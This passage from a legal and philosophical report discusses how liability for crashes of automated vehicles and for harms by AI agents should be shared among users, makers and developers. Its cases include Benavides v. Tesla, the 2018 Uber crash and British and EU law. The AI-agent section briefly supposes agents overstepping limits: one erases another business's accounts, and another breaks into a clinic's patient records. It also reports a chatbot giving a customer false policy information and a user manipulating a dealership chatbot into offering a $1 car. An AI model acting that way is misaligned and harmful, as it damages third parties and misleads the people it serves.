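### Abraham, Rabin and Calo on who owns the car

Abraham and Rabin's proposed manufacturers' fund addresses this objection partly through its timing. It would start only once automated vehicles are common, when they expect the cars themselves to cause most accidents. The fund's exception for owners' negligence also gives owners a reason to look after their cars.

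The law professor Ryan Calo replied that legal scholars have a limited ability to foresee how technology and law will develop. According to Abraham and Rabin's *The Future is Almost Here* (2019), he called their framework "sensible and well thought out" but doubted that individuals would keep owning their cars. Technology companies or cities might own them instead, and a company that owns and operates its fleet has different incentives from one that sells cars. Abraham and Rabin ask what the relevant differences would be.

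If one company makes, owns and maintains a robotaxi, manufacturer-only liability makes it pay for crashes caused by its own poor maintenance. But a delivery firm that buys its cars from a separate manufacturer can save money by neglecting them while the manufacturer pays for the crashes. Calo's prediction about ownership therefore weakens the objection to manufacturer-only liability, whatever its effect on Abraham and Rabin's proposal.

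They have a better answer to the suggestion that software companies may become the central players. They would charge the contributions to whichever company was mainly responsible for the vehicle. If Google paid only for software failures and Ford only for hardware failures, a victim would again face the litigation that the fund is supposed to avoid. Charging one company solves this problem, but the fund would still have to give the other company a reason to make its part safe.

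### The user's remaining duties in British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines what the user still has to do. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in an authorised vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while its self-driving feature is on. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives.

The protection has limits that match what a driver on call can do:

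- It ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out, unless the car itself then breaches certain authorisation requirements.
- A user who takes over and drives below the standard of a careful and competent driver is responsible for offences that result.
- Someone who deliberately interferes with the car's equipment to use self-driving where it is not authorised loses the protection.
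- The user still counts as the driver for other purposes, and the immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications. Being drunk in the driver's seat can therefore remain an offence.

These rules concern criminal liability, so they do not decide who compensates the victim. The earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation by requiring a single insurer to cover both the driver and the victim, as Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains. Under section 4 of the 2018 Act, the insurer can limit an insured owner's own claim if the accident resulted from a failure to install an update that the owner should have known was safety-critical. The insurer still pays other victims, such as the cyclist, but can recover that money from the owner to the extent that the policy allows.

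Britain has no experience yet to show whether users carry out the duties that the 2024 Act leaves them. Much of the Act was still waiting for secondary legislation in late July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Most of the part that governs permits for automated passenger services had come into force on 15 May, but the government had not yet responded to a consultation that covered the authorisation of vehicles, on which the user-in-charge's immunity depends. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market vehicles to the British public unless the vehicles are legally recognised as able to drive themselves. As of October 2026, nobody had launched a fully autonomous passenger service in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous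 transport in London?* (2026).

### Divided fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American jury has already divided the blame for a crash between a manufacturer and a careless driver. On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). He hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

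Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, but in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*), or about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

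McGee was driving a level 2 car and was liable for his own negligence, so manufacturer-only liability cannot have caused his inattention. Being liable did not keep him watching the road, though one crash cannot show how many other drivers liability does keep attentive. The case is a reminder that people who drop their phones don't always weigh the consequences of a crash.

The plaintiffs' case against Tesla was largely about preventing such lapses. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The first two measures limit what a careless user can do. A manufacturer that has to pay part of the cost of users' carelessness has a reason to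 install them.

The Chamber, a business federation that supports Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause needless braking and other crashes. It argues that McGee was steering and accelerating himself, and that such verdicts will discourage manufacturers from offering safety technology. That danger is real if adding a useful feature makes a company pay more than leaving it out would have. But the Chamber's case against making Tesla pay for this crash does not show that manufacturers should never be liable for misuse they could cheaply prevent.

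The jury's percentages also differ from the fixed split that failed in the example. With a fixed one-third share, the maker would gain only about 9 of the 28 that a better design could save, too little to justify spending 25. A jury that divides fault according to conduct can assign the maker a larger share for leaving out a worthwhile precaution and a smaller one for including it. The driver can likewise reduce his share by watching the road.

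## Sharing responsibility among users, makers and developers of AI agents

### Blaming someone who could not have helped

Holding users liable for inattention may give them a reason to watch the road, but it is unfair if watching would not have helped. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) accept that users have a duty to watch and intervene as long as this prevents accidents. If self-driving cars cut accidents by 15 percent and alert users cut deaths by another 15 percent, users should stay alert, but only for dangers a person could reasonably anticipate in time.

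They doubt that people can carry out this duty once the cars drive as well as the average human. Between 2005 and 2009, German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. If a self-driving car had one every 2 million, someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would wait 133 years on average for an accident and would have to be ready for it on every trip. A user who stays ready may also override the car when nothing is wrong, so interventions might eventually cause more accidents than they prevent.

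At that stage, they argue, blaming the user is a form of defamation. When a state condemns someone for causing a death through inattention, it makes a claim about that person that ought to be true. The claim is false if people cannot concentrate for that long or react that fast.

This argument limits who can be blamed, but not who can be made to pay, since people can be required to pay without being accused of wrongdoing. It also depends on what people can do, so it may rule out blaming the bored supervisor of a very reliable level 2 car as well as the passenger in a level 4 car. It would not rule out blaming George McGee, who was looking for his phone instead of watching the road.

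### A pool that all users pay into

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think that users can owe money even when they have done nothing wrong, because they chose to use a machine that puts other people at risk. Each user could pay for the crashes of their own car, or all users could share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on miles driven.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject individual responsibility because it depends too much on luck. Two people may ride in identical cars on similar roads, and a child may run in front of only one of them. Thomas Nagel accepts that luck can affect blame, but only for drivers who were already at fault. On his view, a speeding driver who kills a child is more to blame than one who speeds down an empty street. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because anyone who takes a car knowingly puts others at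 some risk. Nagel's view would then leave even the most careful driver fully subject to bad luck, which they find absurd. In a shared pool, people pay only for the risk they took, which is much the same for all users.

A flat pool does not reward individual care. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million owners each pay $200 a year because each car causes $200 of expected harm. One owner could reduce her car's expected harm by $50 by cleaning its sensors every week, which would take $10 worth of her time and effort. If she does, the pool saves $50, but her charge falls by only a two-hundredth of a cent. Charging by the mile would give her a reason to drive less, but not to clean the sensors.

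However, a fair pool does not have to charge every owner the same amount. The case for equal shares depends on owners imposing equal risks, and an owner who neglects the car's sensors imposes a greater risk than one who cleans them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin themselves would cover only accidents caused by cars that are well maintained, up to date and free of tampering. Negligent owners would therefore remain responsible for their negligence, as they do under the exception in Abraham and Rabin's fund.

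A pool that only users pay into gives makers no reason to improve their designs. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would therefore hold makers partly liable, but not so heavily that they stop developing cars that would save lives.

### Who supervises the car

People who have lost a relative may want to see someone punished, which a pool does not provide. Nyholm (2017) raises this problem in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, but he thinks true responsibility gaps, of the kind Matthias described, are much rarer than many philosophers suppose.

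A machine's unpredictability does not excuse its user, since someone who switches on a dangerous device knowing that it behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does. Nyholm concludes that there could be a responsibility gap only if the machine acted independently of people, and a self-driving car does not. People choose its destination, program the rules it follows, supervise it, and can stop or modify it. He compares this to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and is responsible for it.

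Two crashes in 2016 show that the supervisor can differ from case to case. In February, a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". In cases modelled on these, Nyholm holds the engineers responsible if they monitor and update the car, and the person inside if that person supervises it and can take over. To find the responsible person, he would ask who can start or stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands how it works.

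These questions would help members of Loh and Misselhorn's responsibility network work out what each of them has to do. The questions should also cover whether the person had time to act. Someone who can stop the car in principle, but not in the half-second available, is a supervisor in name only, and blaming that person would be the defamation described above.

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that the answers to the questions may be different people. Suppose a car crashes on the way to a grocery store. The owner chose the store, and the programmers determined how the car would get there. The owner and the programmers each collaborate with the car but not with each other, and neither directs the whole trip as the adult directs the robbery. If each of them gets a little of the blame, the total may still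 be less than the harm seems to deserve.

De Jong concludes that responsibility gaps remain, but the grocery trip is better evidence for the problem of many hands, since it shows that responsibility is hard to divide, not that nobody has any. The trip does raise a problem for Loh and Misselhorn's claim that the members of a network share a primary goal, because an owner and a programmer who never work together may not share one. They still owe care to other people on the roads, since that duty does not depend on collaboration.

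### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He models this on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child purely through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous of him to walk away.

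Kiener imagines a car whose software mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. The engineer and the owner are both answerable, and in a realistic case so are testers, regulators, interface designers and others. It is impractical to hold all of them answerable and unjust to pick out a few. One way around this dilemma is for someone to take responsibility voluntarily, so that others can hold that person answerable without injustice.

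On this view, a large responsibility network can be a burden for the victim, who may face dozens of people who each owe an explanation. The dilemma is less serious for compensation, because a legislature can name one payer in advance and let that payer recover part of the cost from the others, without implying that the payer is most to blame. Answerability is also a weak incentive to take care, since people who did their best can often satisfy it by saying so.

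None of the other writers discusses Loh and Misselhorn's paper, so the consequences drawn here for its network come from applying those writers' arguments. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin wrote before it appeared, as did Nyholm, whom Loh and Misselhorn cite. De Jong and Kiener do not cite the paper.

### The supervisor in the 2018 Uber crash

Sharing responsibility can also weaken a company's incentive to help a human supervisor prevent a crash, because the company can shift blame to the supervisor. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) identifies this danger in the death of a pedestrian whom an Uber test car hit one night in March 2018, while Rafaela Vasquez was supervising the car alone.

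The car's software detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, then kept reclassifying it as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". It alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact, in which time a car at 39 mph travels about 11 feet. Vasquez believed an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it. The system would probably have prevented the crash, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents.

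Early reports suggested that Vasquez had been watching a video on her phone. She said she was only listening to it and was looking at a work phone, because Uber had told her to monitor messages there. Uber said she was supposed to do this only when not driving. The Safety Board found that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and its chair also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". A whistleblower described Uber as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". A second supervisor could have handled the messages, but Uber would have had to pay another employee. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

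Clatterbuck and colleagues call this a perverse incentive. In Loh and Misselhorn's stricter sense, the incentive would be perverse only if holding supervisors responsible made testing more dangerous, and one crash cannot show that. Uber also bore some of the consequences, since it suspended its self-driving programme after the crash. But the case shows how a company can keep a human in the car to take responsibility while making it hard for that person to do the job.

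### How people divide the blame

Public opinion may make this strategy more attractive. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. In one experiment, with 786 participants, each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

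The table gives the average ratings for cases in which the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in.

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Machines received lower ratings when they shared control with a human than when they shared it with another machine. When only the second driver made a mistake, by steering a safe car into a pedestrian, human and machine drivers both received ratings between 81 and 87, so the lower ratings did not reflect general leniency towards machines.

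A further experiment with 779 participants included cars with a single driver. A machine that drove alone and failed to avoid a pedestrian received a rating of 76, but a machine that made the same mistake received only 60 if a human supervisor also failed to react. This difference disappeared when 973 participants judged dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when both driver and machine err. The *Benavides* jury assigned Tesla only a third of the responsibility, which fits this pattern, but it heard weeks of detail about one crash, while the participants read short, invented stories. A lawyer could tell a jury about disabled brakes and distracting work messages. The rating of 33 that participants gave to the occupant of a fully autonomous car is more troubling, because people apparently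 assign some blame even to someone who had no part in the driving and no chance to intervene.

### What changes with AI agents

An AI agent carries out complex tasks, such as making investments or booking travel, with little supervision. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply Nyholm's approach to these systems. To be accountable, an agent would have to understand the moral reasons for and against its actions, and in 2024 the group did not expect agents to do this soon. Responsibility therefore falls on users and developers, and the developer's design affects how they share it. A developer might offer several investment agents, from cautious to daring, so that users take some responsibility for the risk they choose. The developer may still have a duty not to offer an agent that would put a client's savings into lottery tickets.

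The user of an agent is more like a car's owner than its driver. She chooses the task and decides what the agent may access, but often cannot follow each step. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to delete old files from a server that she shares with another business. She lets it delete anything on the server, and it erases the other business's accounts. If it made 5,000 deletions in a minute, it would be unfair to blame her for not catching the mistake. But she could easily have limited it to her own folder. A careless-user defence for agents should therefore depend on whether the user took care over instructions and permissions, not on whether she watched constantly. Courts could often check this, because computer systems usually record who granted which access.

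Users of software agents also face less personal risk than drivers do. In the earlier example, attention was worthwhile for a driver who bore more than a sixth of the harm to others, partly because it also prevented some of the driver's own injuries. A user who faces no bodily risk doesn't get that benefit, so with the other figures unchanged, she has to bear more than a third of the harm to others before care is worthwhile. An agent may still lose its user's money or files, which gives her some reason to be careful, but she lacks that reason when the agent can harm only other people.

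Developers may be tempted to use customers as Uber used Vasquez. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a developer could try to avoid liability by asking the user to approve an agent's plan at the last second. Approval means little if the user lacks the time or information to judge the plan, as when a shopkeeper clicks "yes" under a list of 5,000 file names without checking them.

Often there is also a business between the developer and the person who deals with the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two such cases, both involving customer-service chatbots:

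- Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- A user manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering him a new car for $1. The dealership did not have to honour the offer.

The outcomes are consistent with a careless-user defence, since the airline's customer relied on the chatbot in good faith, while the dealership's customer set out to exploit it. Companies can also settle some of these questions in advance, as Google did when it promised to assume the legal risk of copyright claims against users of its Duet AI tool.

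### When the developer runs the agent

Some agents have no outside user. Suppose a developer is testing its own agent, and the agent breaks into a clinic's patient records. The clinic does not find out for three months.

When a developer runs its own agent, it chooses the task, sets the permissions and is in the best position to stop the agent. The answer to each of Nyholm's questions is then the same company, as it is for Waymo's robotaxis. There is also no outside user who could become careless because the developer pays. The three-month delay raises a different problem. Liability gives a company little reason to be careful if victims do not find out who harmed them.

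### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet. Like any other manufacturer, its developer is liable for harm caused by defects, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

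A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the harm, but not because someone else's conduct also contributed. If the delivery firm's car was defective, the injured cyclist could claim in full from the maker, even though the firm's employee had put off installing the correction. National law would determine whether the maker could then recover part of the money from the firm. These rules protect the victim without necessarily freeing the careless user from the cost. If the car had injured the employee instead, the delay could have reduced the employee's compensation.

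The directive will help fewer victims of AI agents than of cars. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not the loss of data used for professional purposes or purely financial losses. The business whose accounts the shopkeeper's agent erased would have no claim under it, and neither would an investor whose agent made bad trades. They would have to rely on contracts or national negligence rules, under which they may have to show who was careless.
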